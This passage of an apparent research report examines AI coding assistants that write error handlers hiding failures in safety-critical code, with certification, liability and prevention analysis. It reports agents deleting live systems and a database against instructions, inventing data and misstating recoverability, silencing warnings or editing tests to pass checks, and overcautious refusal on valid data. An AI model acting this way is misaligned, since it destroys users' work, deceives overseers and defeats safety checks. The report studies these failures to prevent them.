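| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm program stalls while processing an alarm. No further alarms reach the operators |
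| 14:41 | The main server fails. A backup takes over, with the alarm program still stalled |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails too |
| 15:05 to 15:41 | Three high-voltage lines sag into trees and switch off |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server. The alarms still don't work |
| 16:06 | A fourth line switches off under the extra load, and the blackout begins to spread |

The manufacturer's engineers later traced the stall to a race condition, a fault that appears only when two parts of a program happen to use the same data at the same time. Human programmers had written the code, and the fault had stayed dormant through years of use.

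FirstEnergy's alarm program stopped producing alarms without crashing or returning an error. A screen without alarms looks the same whether the grid is healthy or the alarm program is stuck, and for over an hour nobody in the control room realised anything was wrong with the computers. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility telephoned about a line that had briefly switched off, but FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for it and trusted their screens.

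Two safeguards failed in ways that matter for AI-written code. The backup server copied the stalled program along with everything else, so it didn't help, just as the second navigation unit didn't help on Ariane 5. After the restart, the computer staff confirmed that all the expected programs were running, but nobody asked the operators whether alarms were arriving. An AI assistant that writes a health check will often write the same test the staff used, because checking that a process is running takes one line of code, while checking that it works means sending a trial alarm and confirming that it appears.

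With alarms, the operators could have reduced the load on the remaining lines before the fourth one failed. The software was only one of the causes. The task force also blamed untrimmed trees, poor planning and weak regional oversight. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the blackout caused about 90 additional deaths in New York City.

### Safety calculators for construction sites

One study, *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, has directly tested AI-written code for a physical safety task. It examines what might happen if construction workers asked a chatbot for their own safety calculators. The study used 150 invented requests, written in the style of a safety manager, a foreman or a labourer, for tasks such as checking a trench or a scaffold. GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote a Python script for every request.

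Of the 450 scripts, 384 (85.3%) ran, and 174 of those (45.3%) gave results that broke the rules of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. Only 16% of all the scripts contained error handling. GPT-4o-Mini's scripts ran most often, at 94.7%, but 56.3% of those that ran gave wrong results. The fact that a script runs is therefore weak evidence that its answer is safe.

These figures do not show failure masking. The wrong results came from logic errors, such as a scaffold calculation that used a safety factor of 2 where OSHA requires 4. These errors raised no exceptions for a handler to suppress. The 16% is the share of scripts that contained constructs such as `try` and `except`, regardless of how they handled the error, so it mainly supports the complaint that assistants check too little.

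The study also measured invented data, which is closer to failure masking, and reports that models made up missing values in 64.7% of scripts for the safety manager and 87.3% for the labourer. If a request for a trench calculator left out the soil type, a script might assume Type A, the firmest soil. For a trench 15 feet deep, OSHA's standard slopes need 11.25 feet of horizontal space on each side in Type A soil and 22.5 feet in Type C, the weakest. A worker in Type C soil who trusted the default would dig walls twice as steep as the rules allow.

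But the researcher's system prompt banned scripts that ask the user for input and instructed the models to "hardcode realistic test variables for any missing information". A model that followed these instructions was marked down for inventing data. The models could still have printed a warning, so the rates aren't meaningless, but they don't show what the models would do without these instructions. The study also defines this measure in two opposite ways, once as inventing data and once as warning the user about the gap. Given the prompt, the high rates more likely refer to invention.

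Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the scripts, but two software developers checked 90 of them and agreed closely with its grades. All three models tested were small and cheap, and companies have since released much stronger ones. No construction workers took part. The finding about how the scripts present results still holds despite these limits. Nearly a third of the scripts printed a number, such as a maximum load, but not whether the user's own setup was safe, so even a correct calculation can leave the user unaware of a danger.

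### Outages linked to AI coding tools

The most discussed outages are at Amazon, and most public information about them comes from press reports that the company disputes. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption to one of its cloud services in December 2025. Engineers had let the agent make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the system it was working on. Amazon confirmed the interruption, which affected a tool for tracking costs in one region of mainland China. The company blamed an engineer's overly broad access permissions and said the same thing could have happened with any tool.

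The newspaper reported in March that Amazon had called engineers to a meeting about a series of failures in its online shop, and that an internal note had listed AI-assisted changes among the causes. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code.

Both sides agree that an agent took part in the December interruption, but they disagree about whether to blame the agent or the permissions. Neither account mentions a handler that hid an error, and deleting a running system is not a silent failure. The Cloudflare and Google outages described earlier involved error handling, but neither company attributed the code to AI.

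An incident at Replit, which runs an AI coding service, is closer to masking. In July 2025 its agent deleted the live database of a customer, the investor Jason Lemkin, while under instructions from him to change nothing. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and apologised. Lemkin also said that the agent had filled a database with invented people and wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the deleted data. These claims concern what the agent did and told him, so they don't show how code it had written would respond to an error.

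Vendor surveys collect opinions but don't identify the causes of failures. In RunSafe's survey, 73% of respondents rated the cybersecurity risk of AI-generated code as moderate or higher, but their ratings don't show whether any of them had experienced a failure.

No injury or product recall appears to have been publicly attributed to error handling written by an AI assistant. This is only limited reassurance, because public records rarely show who or what wrote the faulty code. FDA's database lists the cause of the Tandem recall as "Software Design Change", which could cover a change by a person or an agent. Where developers use assistants against company policy, the manufacturer may not know either. Much of the AI-written code in these sectors is also too recent to have a long safety record.

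### What carries over to certified code

The explanation that training rewards masking doesn't depend on Python, since a training machine lacks a radar or a relay whichever language the model writes. C and Ada offer the same opportunities to mask failures. In Ada, for example, the empty catch-all is written `when others => null;`.

```ada
exception
   when others => null;
```

The rates may not carry over. The figure of about 14 broad handlers per 100 commits reflects what Python developers accepted in open-source projects, whereas a certified product has written requirements, independent reviewers and tests that deliberately cause faults. Suppose an assistant writes 20 masking handlers in a braking controller and 20 in the simulator that tests it. If certification removes 90% of those in the controller and ordinary review removes 30% of those in the simulator, 2 remain in the controller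 and 14 in the simulator. The percentages are invented, but they show why the surrounding software deserves attention even if the process for the controller works well. The same reasoning applies to a pump's phone app and a utility's alarm server.

Nobody has published figures on how many failure-masking handlers AI assistants write in certified C or Ada, or on how many the certification process removes. AUMOVIO has hundreds of production functions, many with their requirements attached, which is much of what a measurement would need. Its engineers could test each generated function with a dead sensor, a missing pointer or a stale value and compare the response with the requirement.

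## Whether certification can rely on code written by an assistant

A manufacturer doesn't need to know how often its AI assistant writes error handlers that mask failures if later checks find them all. Safety standards already treat compilers, code generators and test tools largely this way. Most standards require tool qualification, the evidence that a tool can be trusted, only where nobody fully checks the tool's output. A company can therefore use an unqualified assistant to write certified software, as long as its checks are thorough and don't rely on the same assistant. Keeping the checks independent is getting harder because assistants can also write the requirements and the tests.

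### Tool qualification in aviation

DO-178C leaves the details of tool qualification to a companion document, DO-330. A team has to qualify a tool if the tool replaces, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies the output, according to *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the two organisations that publish these documents.

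How much evidence the team needs depends on what the tool could do wrong. The *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* from LDRA, which sells test tools, lists three criteria for judging this. The examples here apply those criteria to AI.

- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error. A coding assistant belongs here.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool automates a check, and the team uses the result to drop some other step. An AI reviewer would belong here if the team skipped its robustness tests because the reviewer had approved the error handling.
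- **Criterion 3:** the tool could only fail to detect an error. This would cover the same AI reviewer if the team kept its robustness tests.

The criterion and the software's level together give a tool qualification level (TQL).

| Use of the AI tool | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code (criterion 1) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
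| Reviews code and replaces another step (criterion 2) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Reviews code and replaces no other step (criterion 3) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1, the strictest level, has 76 objectives, while TQL-5 has 14. According to the test tool supplier Rapita Systems, testing a tool at the strictest levels takes nearly as much rigour as testing level A software. At TQL-5, a team can treat the tool as a black box and needs no evidence of how it was developed.

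If an assistant wrote level A flight-control code and nobody checked the code, the assistant would need to be qualified to TQL-1. But the Forum for Aeronautical Software explains that a team can skip qualification if it verifies the code independently of the tool. Aerospace projects typically leave their compilers unqualified because tests of the finished software also test the compiler's output.

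An assistant could qualify for the same exemption as a compiler, but ordinary tests are less effective at catching its mistakes. A compiler bug usually produces wrong results in code that the tests run, whereas tests often miss error handlers that mask failures.

### Cars, industrial systems and medical devices

Under Part 8 of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, a team rates each tool on two scales. Tool impact (TI) is whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. Tool error detection (TD) is how confident the team can be that its process will prevent or detect such an error. The two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL), which is higher when the team needs more confidence in the tool.

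| | TD1: high confidence | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: anything less |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1: the tool can't cause or miss an error | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2: the tool could cause or miss an error | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At TCL2 and TCL3, the team can rely on the tool's record in earlier projects, evaluate how its supplier developed it, validate the tool by testing, or use a tool developed to a safety standard. For TCL3 tools and the most dangerous functions, the standard favours the last two methods.

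IEC 61508, the general standard, divides tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that contributes to the running program. T2 tools test or analyse the program, so they can miss a defect but can't create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes directly or indirectly to the running program. An assistant that writes code fits T3, even if the programmer uses it inside a text editor.

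The IEC 61508 class, unlike the ISO 26262 level, does not depend on how well the team checks the output. The team needs evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its specification. Without that evidence, the team has to control the failures that the tool's faults could cause in the finished system. Controlling those failures is probably the only realistic option for a language model, since no specification determines what code it will write.

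Medical device makers have no comparable system of levels. FDA's February 2026 guidance, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software*, covers software that manufacturers use to make devices or run their quality systems, including AI tools. It doesn't give recommendations for verifying the software in the device itself. The guidance applies to an AI tool that inspects pumps on a production line, but code that an assistant writes for the pump falls under FDA's older guidance on software validation and the process standards described earlier.

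The new guidance keeps the same reasoning about later checks. In one example, software orders and delivers materials to a production line, and a qualified person checks them before use. FDA does not class this as a high risk, because the person should reject the wrong materials. If the software also does the checking, FDA classes it as a high risk. By analogy, a manufacturer should worry more about an assistant that approves its own error handling than about one whose code an engineer inspects.

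### Classifying an assistant that drafts a brake function

Suppose an assistant drafts this C function for an anti-lock braking system.

```c
uint16_t wheel_speed(void)
{
    static uint16_t last = 0U;
    uint16_t speed = 0U;

    if (read_wheel_sensor(&speed) == SENSOR_OK) {
        last = speed;
    }
    return last;        /* the old value if the sensor has failed */
}
```

Anti-lock brakes prevent a wheel from locking, because a locked front wheel can't steer the car. In simplified form, the controller calculates

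slip = (car speed − wheel speed) / car speed

and releases the brake on a wheel when its slip exceeds about 0.2. Suppose a wheel's sensor fails at 25 metres per second, the driver brakes, and the wheel locks while the car is still moving at 20. The true slip is (20 − 0) / 20 = 1, so the controller should release the brake. But the function still returns 25, which gives a slip of −0.25. The controller takes the wheel to be turning freely and keeps the brake on.

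The assistant could introduce a dangerous error, so its tool impact is TI2. The rest of the classification depends on what the team does with the assistant's draft. These ratings are judgements, and an assessor might disagree.

| What happens to the draft | Would the team find the handler? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It compiles and passes tests that the same assistant wrote | Probably not, because the tests may expect the old value | TD3, so TCL3 |
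| An engineer reviews it, and tests written by people cover normal braking | Perhaps, if the reviewer notices it | TD2, so TCL2 |
| A second engineer reviews every response to an error, and testers disconnect the sensor during braking and compare the result with a written requirement | Very probably | TD1, so TCL1 |

The assistant and its code are the same in all three rows. In the last row, the team doesn't have to qualify the assistant, because it doesn't rely on the assistant being right. But it would have to reach TD1 for every kind of dangerous error the assistant might make. Under ISO 26262, a team that is unsure should choose the more cautious rating.

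A team could support a TD1 rating by planting 60 masking handlers in a copy of the code and having the usual reviewers and testers look for faults without being told about the handlers. If they found 58 of the 60, the true detection rate could still be as low as about 88%. Whether that is high enough depends on how many masking handlers the assistant writes and what they control.

Full verification reduces the time saved by using an assistant. If the assistant drafts a function in a minute and the checks take a day, the manufacturer saves little more than the time spent typing. Manufacturers therefore face more pressure to automate the checks as writing code gets faster.

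### Why a language model is hard to qualify

DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, allowed teams to qualify only deterministic tools, which always give the same output for the same input in the same environment. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so, as *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out, even a fixed model can respond differently to identical inputs.

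*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a tool that checks programs mathematically, distinguishes three sources of variation that matter when verification uses a language model.

- The same model can give different results from one run to the next. Engineers can reduce this by turning off the random choice and fixing the random seed, although the computers that run the model may still introduce small differences.
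- A new version of the model can behave differently. Engineers can keep using one version, or compare each new version with stored results from the old one.
- Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the result even when the meaning stays the same. The survey considers this the hardest to control.

Version changes are a particular problem under IEC 61508, which requires a team to qualify each new version of a tool. The team can reuse old evidence if it can show that the differences don't matter and that significant new faults are unlikely. A compiler's supplier can list what changed, but retraining a language model can change its behaviour on tasks that nobody meant to affect. A vendor such as Cursor can release a retrained model several times a day.

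Testing the assistant also gives weaker assurance than it may seem. Suppose a team gives it 1,000 representative tasks and finds no masked failures. With 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 15 masking functions in a product with 5,000 functions. This estimate assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones engineers will write, and the team would have to repeat the test for the assistant's next version.

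At TQL-1 to TQL-4, qualification also covers the tools used to build the tool. The Forum for Aeronautical Software explains that these need qualification if nobody verifies their output. For a language model, these tools could include the software that trained it and the graders that rewarded its code. An aircraft manufacturer normally can't inspect either.

ELISA, a Linux Foundation project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, discussed these difficulties at a workshop in June 2026. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026) raised further questions about how developers trained a model, how often it gives false results and whether anyone can explain its decisions. The slides concluded that a human has to stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes.

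A team can still use code that a language model wrote. Once the assistant has written the brake function, it is an ordinary text file that engineers can review and test as often as they like, and it won't change if the model does. Human programmers aren't deterministic either, and no standard requires a company to qualify them as tools. Variation matters when the team relies on the tool itself, for example when an AI reviewer approves an error handler that it might have rejected on another run.

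### When the same assistant writes the checks

The most serious objection to relying on existing processes is that an assistant can produce the evidence as well as the code. ELISA's slides list, as examples of AI's value, writing requirements for existing code and generating tests from descriptions in ordinary language. For the brake function, an assistant might write this requirement:

*If the wheel sensor does not respond, the function shall return the last valid speed.*

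The assistant then writes a test that disconnects the sensor and expects the last valid speed. The code meets the requirement, the test passes, and every line of code traces to a requirement. But the requirement, the code and the test are all based on the mistaken assumption that an old wheel speed is safe to use for any length of time.

Suppose an assistant writes 100 error handlers that mask failures, code review finds 60% of them, and fault injection finds 90%. If the two checks miss handlers independently, 100 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 4 remain. Now suppose half the handlers respond to faults that the requirements don't mention, so testers never inject them. Only review can find those 50, and it misses 20. The two checks together miss 2 of the other 50, so 22 remain. If the same assistant also does the review and flags none of the 50 unmentioned cases, 52 remain. These percentages are invented, but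 Ariane 5's two navigation units failed together for a similar reason, since both ran the same software.

Safety standards require independence to keep people from approving their own mistakes. Under DO-178C, verification is independent when it is done by someone other than the item's developer, or by a tool equivalent to a human check. At level A, 30 of the 71 objectives require independence, compared with 5 of 62 at level C. Where DO-178C requires independence for detailed tests, the person who writes the test cases should not be the one who wrote the code.

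ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 grade a reviewer's independence by organisational distance from the people who did the work. For the main safety reviews in ISO 26262, the lowest grade requires a different person, and the highest requires someone independent of the responsible department in management, resources and release authority. Under IEC 61508, a safety assessor may have to be an independent person, department or organisation, depending on the risk.

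These definitions concern people and their employers. Two engineers in separate departments could give the same requirement to the same assistant, one asking for code and the other for tests. The engineers would be organisationally independent, but the code and tests could share the assistant's assumptions. The rule on when to qualify a tool handles this better, because it exempts a tool from qualification only if a team verifies the output independently of the tool. Tests written by the same assistant don't meet that condition unless somebody checks them separately.

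Using a second model from another company may help, but its mistakes may not be independent of the first model's. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions of a program that students had written separately to the same specification. Across a million test inputs, different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Two models trained on much of the same public code may likewise make related mistakes. It is not known how often AI-written code and AI-written tests share a mistake about error handling in certified products.

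### Human requirements, separate checks and formal proof

Defenders of existing processes can reply that a team doesn't have to give the assistant all these jobs. People who understand the vehicle can write the safety requirements and decide what should happen when a sensor fails. A different person can then verify the code with tests that the assistant didn't write.

Some companies already keep part of this separation. Woven by Toyota, the carmaker's software company, uses AI agents to propose corrections to code that breaks MISRA rules. According to its *Agentic AI for a zero accident future*, the tool never changes the code automatically, and experienced engineers accept or reject each proposal. In the assistant that AUMOVIO tested, verification is a separate tool that the developer can start directly. Zinovyeva and colleagues argue that "a check the agent can skip is not a reliable check",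 but even a check it can't skip can have the wrong pass criterion.

Formal verification offers stronger evidence, because it uses mathematics to show that a program has a stated property for every input covered by the analysis. For a corrected brake function that returns a status as well as a speed, the property might be:

for every call: sensor status ≠ OK ⇒ returned status = INVALID

A handler that returned an old speed marked as valid would violate the property, even if the speed was plausible. Aviation engineers already do this kind of work. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) describes using formal verification to show that a drone's code met critical safety properties, partly to support DO-178C's objectives for verifiability and accuracy.

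Formal proof also reduces the problem of variation between runs. An unqualified assistant can suggest a proof, and a small deterministic program can check it. If the check succeeds, it doesn't matter that the assistant might suggest a different proof on another run. DO-330 includes guidance on using a qualified tool to verify an unqualified tool's output, so this arrangement fits the existing framework.

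A proof is only as useful as the property it proves. If an assistant chose to prove that the function always returns a speed between 0 and 100, the version that masks failures could pass. Human-owned requirements therefore matter more than the choice of verification method, because reviewers, testers and provers all compare the code with them. If an engineer approves a requirement after reading the assistant's draft for ten seconds, that requirement is only formally human-owned.

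### Rules on AI inside products

Most of what regulators have published about AI in 2025 and 2026 concerns products that contain AI, such as a landing system that recognises runways with a neural network. The model in such a product makes decisions while the product is in use. If an assistant wrote the code for a conventional brake controller, no model runs in the car, and the code can be as predictable as code written by a person.

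In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal covers machine learning systems that learn from data, and EASA plans to extend it to generative AI later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published further draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation. An aviation industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is due at the end of 2026, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026). The standard comes from a joint European and American group whose main task is to support the certification of aeronautical systems that use AI.

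FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 deals with medical devices that contain generative AI. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes the paper's warning that such devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for traditional testing to be practical. That warning doesn't apply to an insulin controller merely because an assistant wrote its code, since the controller still has a limited set of inputs, including a dead sensor, that testers can try.

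### Statements on AI used to write software

Much less has been published on AI as a development tool. The clearest regulatory statement is in a paper that EASA (2026) prepared for an aviation conference in September. EASA writes that AI-based tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification", but that an organisation relying on the output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper doesn't mention coding assistants and isn't binding, but its position is the same as the existing one for other tools.

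The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't appear to have published an equivalent statement. Its 2025 notice *Generative AI Tools and Services* governs the agency's own employees and contractors. *BWB and AI* (2026), by the aviation consultancy JDA Solutions, notes that no FAA rule or advisory circular covers AI-based aircraft design. The consultancy expects the FAA to hold such designs to existing safety and validation requirements, and not to accept AI output as a substitute for engineering judgement.

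FDA doesn't appear to have issued specific guidance on AI-written device code either. *AI-Accelerated Development, FDA-Ready Evidence*, by the consultancy AlvaMed, describes a product that made fixed clinical calculations and whose developers reportedly used generative AI. AlvaMed concluded that using coding assistants should not by itself be a significant regulatory obstacle, but this is its own reading of FDA's guidance, not a decision by the agency.

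MISRA's position, described earlier, is the most specific. According to Rozenau, the committee wants extra scrutiny because language models lack the deterministic guarantees of code generators that work from diagrams.

It is less clear whether an assistant's code can meet IEC 61508. In July 2025, a contributor to a system safety mailing list wrote in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the "quick answer" to whether procedural code from a language model can satisfy such standards is "no". This is an informal opinion that the standard's committee hasn't adopted. It seems to conflict with EASA's position, but the two may concern different situations. An assistant's code alone can't satisfy a process standard, which also requires evidence about requirements, design and testing, but people might still produce that evidence afterwards.

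The draft international standard ISO 22440 may eventually give a fuller answer. It mainly concerns AI components in safety systems, but ELISA notes that it also has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The ISO 26262 committee doesn't appear to have published a position on AI-written code, so car manufacturers themselves have to apply the existing tool confidence levels to assistants.

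### Liability for a hidden fault

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Under it, a manufacturer can be liable for injury even if it wasn't careless. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it.

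A pump manufacturer is responsible for its pump, including components it chose to integrate, whether a person or an assistant wrote the defective code. It can't escape a patient's claim by showing that somebody else contributed to the damage or by excluding liability in a contract. The manufacturer might try to recover the money from the assistant's vendor, but it is less clear whether the patient could sue the vendor directly. Under the European Union's *PE-CONS 7/24* (2024), the text of the directive before signature, software is a product, but the recitals exclude "the mere source code of software" as information.

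Suppose the insulin pump's handler returns 110 after the sensor fails, and a patient who needed a correction dose ends up in hospital. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the recitals say expectations are especially high for life-sustaining medical devices. They also say that a product that relies on the internet could be defective if it becomes unsafe when the connection drops. A pump that becomes unsafe when its sensor fails is similar.

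It is hard to prove what happened. Courts must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use, and the recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. A pump that shows a steady 110 after its sensor fails doesn't obviously malfunction. The patient may not know about the failure, and the error handler left no record of it.

Three other provisions could help the patient.

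- If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. This might include source code, test results, review records and perhaps the prompts given to the assistant. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume a defect.
- The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. The recitals say this includes a product that can't log its operation as EU or national law requires.
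- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes the rest.

The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption. The presumption about logging applies only where the law required the log, so missing logs don't automatically prove a defect. A disclosure order can't recover a record that the software never made. If no law required the log, the handler that hid the fault from the pump would also make it harder to prove in court, and the patient may have to rely on the source code or an expert who can reproduce the failure.

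Some of the manufacturer's possible defences look weak. It can avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time could not have revealed the defect. But an engineer can find `return 110` by reading the function or disconnecting the sensor, so it isn't enough that the company's own tests missed it. It is also a defence that the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements, but a voluntary coding standard is not a legal requirement. If a software update within the manufacturer's control introduced the handler, the manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that the pump was safe when it was first sold.

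A patient has three years to sue from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the responsible company. A masked failure can delay that starting point, but the right to compensation generally expires after ten years even if nobody has discovered the fault.

The directive gives manufacturers a practical reason to keep records of both the device's failures and the assistant's work. A log showing that the pump detected a dead sensor and sounded its alarm could help the manufacturer rebut a patient's claim, although a review record showing that nobody read the error handler would support that claim.

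## Whether instructions, automatic checks and language design can prevent it

Keeping a masking handler out of the code costs less than finding it in review or in court. A manufacturer can tell its AI assistant not to write such handlers, block them with automatic checks, or choose a programming language that makes them harder to write. AI companies can also change how they train their models. Each approach should prevent some masked failures, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

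### Telling the assistant not to hide errors

Developers usually put standing instructions in a context file, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which the agent loads at the start of a session. *NO MOCKS, NO FALLBACKS, FAIL FAST, FAIL LOUD*, published by the developer ericflo, gives a typical example written by Claude Opus. It bans `except: pass` and all fallbacks, and tells the agent to crash at once on anything unexpected. These rules may suit a web prototype, but in an insulin pump they would forbid the preset basal rate that keeps the patient safe when the sensor fails. A pump team could instead tell the agent to use substitute data only where a written requirement specifies it, as suggested earlier, and to pass every other error to the caller.

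Agents may not obey such rules. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes a context file as prose that an agent may or may not read and act on.

The closest field evidence concerns logging. Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) examined 4,550 pull requests by coding agents in 81 open-source repositories in *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*. They report that agents failed to comply with constructive logging requests 67% of the time, but that figure appears to rest on only 15 requests, which developers had written into task descriptions for GitHub Copilot. Copilot followed five of them, and with so few cases the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 88%. It followed 3 of the 11 specific requests and 2 of the 4 vague ones, so detailed wording didn't help. The study also covers models as old as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

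Logging is only a proxy for error handling, because a function can log a failed delivery and still return "delivered", or report the failure by raising an exception without logging anything. The logging requests also differ from a rule against silent fallbacks, because most of them were for an addition or a change, while such a rule mainly requires the agent to leave something out.

Two newer studies test whether models follow instructions in general. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) turned instructions from real context files into small programs that check for compliance, and ran them on commits that agents had made under those files. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 60 coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each, and separately scored the rules that go against models' default behavior. A ban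 on fallbacks would be that kind of rule if the complaint that assistants add them by default is right.

| Instructions | Share followed |
|---|---|
| Logging requests in task descriptions | 5 of 15 |
| Requests in context files to add logging | 3 of 36 |
| Checkable instructions in context files, real commits | 59.8% on average |
| All rules in the test tasks | 72.1% to 85.9%, depending on the model |
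| Rules that oppose the model's habits, same tasks | 66.1% to 78.6% |

If models followed a ban on silent fallbacks as often as the average rule in the last row, the best model would still break it in about one case in five. The percentages are rough. An AI judge took part in most of the verdicts in *Harness-IF*, and when the researchers replaced it with another model, the two judges agreed on only 62% of a sample. In the study of real commits, about three in ten of the checking programs didn't faithfully test their instruction.

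The average in real projects mostly combines instructions that agents always followed with instructions they never followed. Voria and colleagues found that agents complied with 54.4% of instructions every time, across all the commits checked, and never complied with 37.3%. Half the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, which exaggerates the split, but it remained when the researchers kept only instructions with at least five relevant commits. A team can therefore learn a lot by checking whether its agent follows a particular rule in the first few pull requests. Neither study reports a separate result for error handling.

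How a team states the rule probably matters too. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 200 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair differed in one fact that made a precaution such as a guard, a backup or another round of tests unnecessary. The table shows how often the agents took the precaution anyway.

| Fact that made the precaution unnecessary | Without the fact | With the fact |
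|---|---|---|
| The failure cannot happen | 39.2% | 30.2% |
| Somebody else already deals with the risk | 21.8% | 20.9% |
| The instruction states how much checking is enough | 78.5% | 26.4% |
| The user has decided to accept the risk | 54.0% | 19.3% |

The last two kinds of fact were in the user's instruction, while the first two were mostly in the repository. Agents may respond better to an explicit limit from the user than to something they have to work out from the code, although the kinds of precaution also differed. For the glucose function, "a timeout has one permitted response, the status TIMEOUT" is probably a better instruction than "avoid needless fallbacks". But Luo and colleagues deliberately stated facts and never wrote "do not add checks", so they didn't test prohibitions. They also counted all kinds of excess caution, not only needless fallbacks in code.

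A strict instruction can make a model too cautious. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, the study of agents that answer questions from faulty databases, also tested telling three GPT-5.6 models to check the data themselves. Wrong answers on faulty data fell to 4.5%, but accuracy on good data fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models mostly refused to answer. A pump that behaved like this would sound frequent false alarms, and its users might learn to dismiss them, as the Therac-25's operators did when they got used to the machine stopping and routinely resumed treatment.

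A reminder can also help with the opposite complaint, that assistants don't consider what might go wrong. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.2 could predict what short programs would do. On inputs that raise an exception, it was right about 15% of the time with the standard prompt and about 81% with a prompt that told it to consider exceptions. The model had much of the necessary knowledge but didn't use it without the reminder. However, predicting an exception is easier than deciding how a pump should respond to one.

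Nobody seems to have published a direct test, on current models, of a rule such as OpenAI's ban on silent defaults, though one would require few resources.

### Blocking masked failures automatically

A linter is a program that checks code against a list of rules without running it. A team can make it a gate, so that nobody can merge a pull request until the code passes. Ouatiti and colleagues recommend this for logging because a gate applies whether or not the agent follows instructions, but they didn't test it.

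The obvious automatic check for Python forbids broad exception handlers. If it rejects a dose calculation that catches `Exception` and returns 0, the agent can pass the check in at least three ways without fixing the problem.

```python
# 1. List the exceptions by name
except (TimeoutError, KeyError, ValueError, ZeroDivisionError):
    return 0

# 2. Switch the rule off for this line
except Exception:  # pylint: disable=broad-exception-caught
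    return 0

# 3. Suppress the exception without an "except"
with suppress(Exception):
    return max(0, (sensor.query() - target) / sensitivity)
return 0
```

The first version is slightly better, because a misspelled name would now stop the program, but a dead sensor still produces a dose of 0. The team can block the second and third versions with more rules, but no rule about how broad a handler can be will block the first.

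Agents do clear warnings, errors and failing tests by masking the failure instead of correcting the bug, and Al Hasan and Biswas give this shortcut its own category in their classification of coding-agent failures. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) gives an example from C#, whose compiler can warn that a value might be missing. The agent silenced the warning by adding an exclamation mark, which tells the compiler to assume the value is there but does nothing when the program runs. A reviewer noticed, and the team wrote a rule requiring an explicit exception for a missing value. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that agents doing security work often renamed variables or added length checks but left the vulnerable call unchanged.

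A stricter automatic check would examine what the handler does. In the dosing code, a team could require every handler to raise an exception or return a `Reading` whose status isn't "OK", and ban default values in lookups of patient settings. These rules would reject all three versions above. The team would have to write them itself and keep the linter's settings where the agent can't edit them, since models that learned to cheat in training have edited test files. The check would also reject some legitimate code, so somebody would have to approve exemptions. It couldn't verify that the resulting alarm reaches anyone.

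Analysers can find masking handlers, as Yuan and colleagues' simple checker did, but we lack evidence that requiring code to pass such a check makes agents write better handlers. The database study offers an analogy, because it compared instructions with checks that the surrounding software enforces. With its best check, the GPT-5.6 models gave at most 1.4% wrong answers on faulty data and were 98.1% accurate on good data, which is far better than any instruction achieved. The design of the check matters a great deal, since a simpler enforced check left 33.9% wrong. With other models, about half of the errors that got past the simpler check came from agents that queried the database again.

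### Giving the model better information

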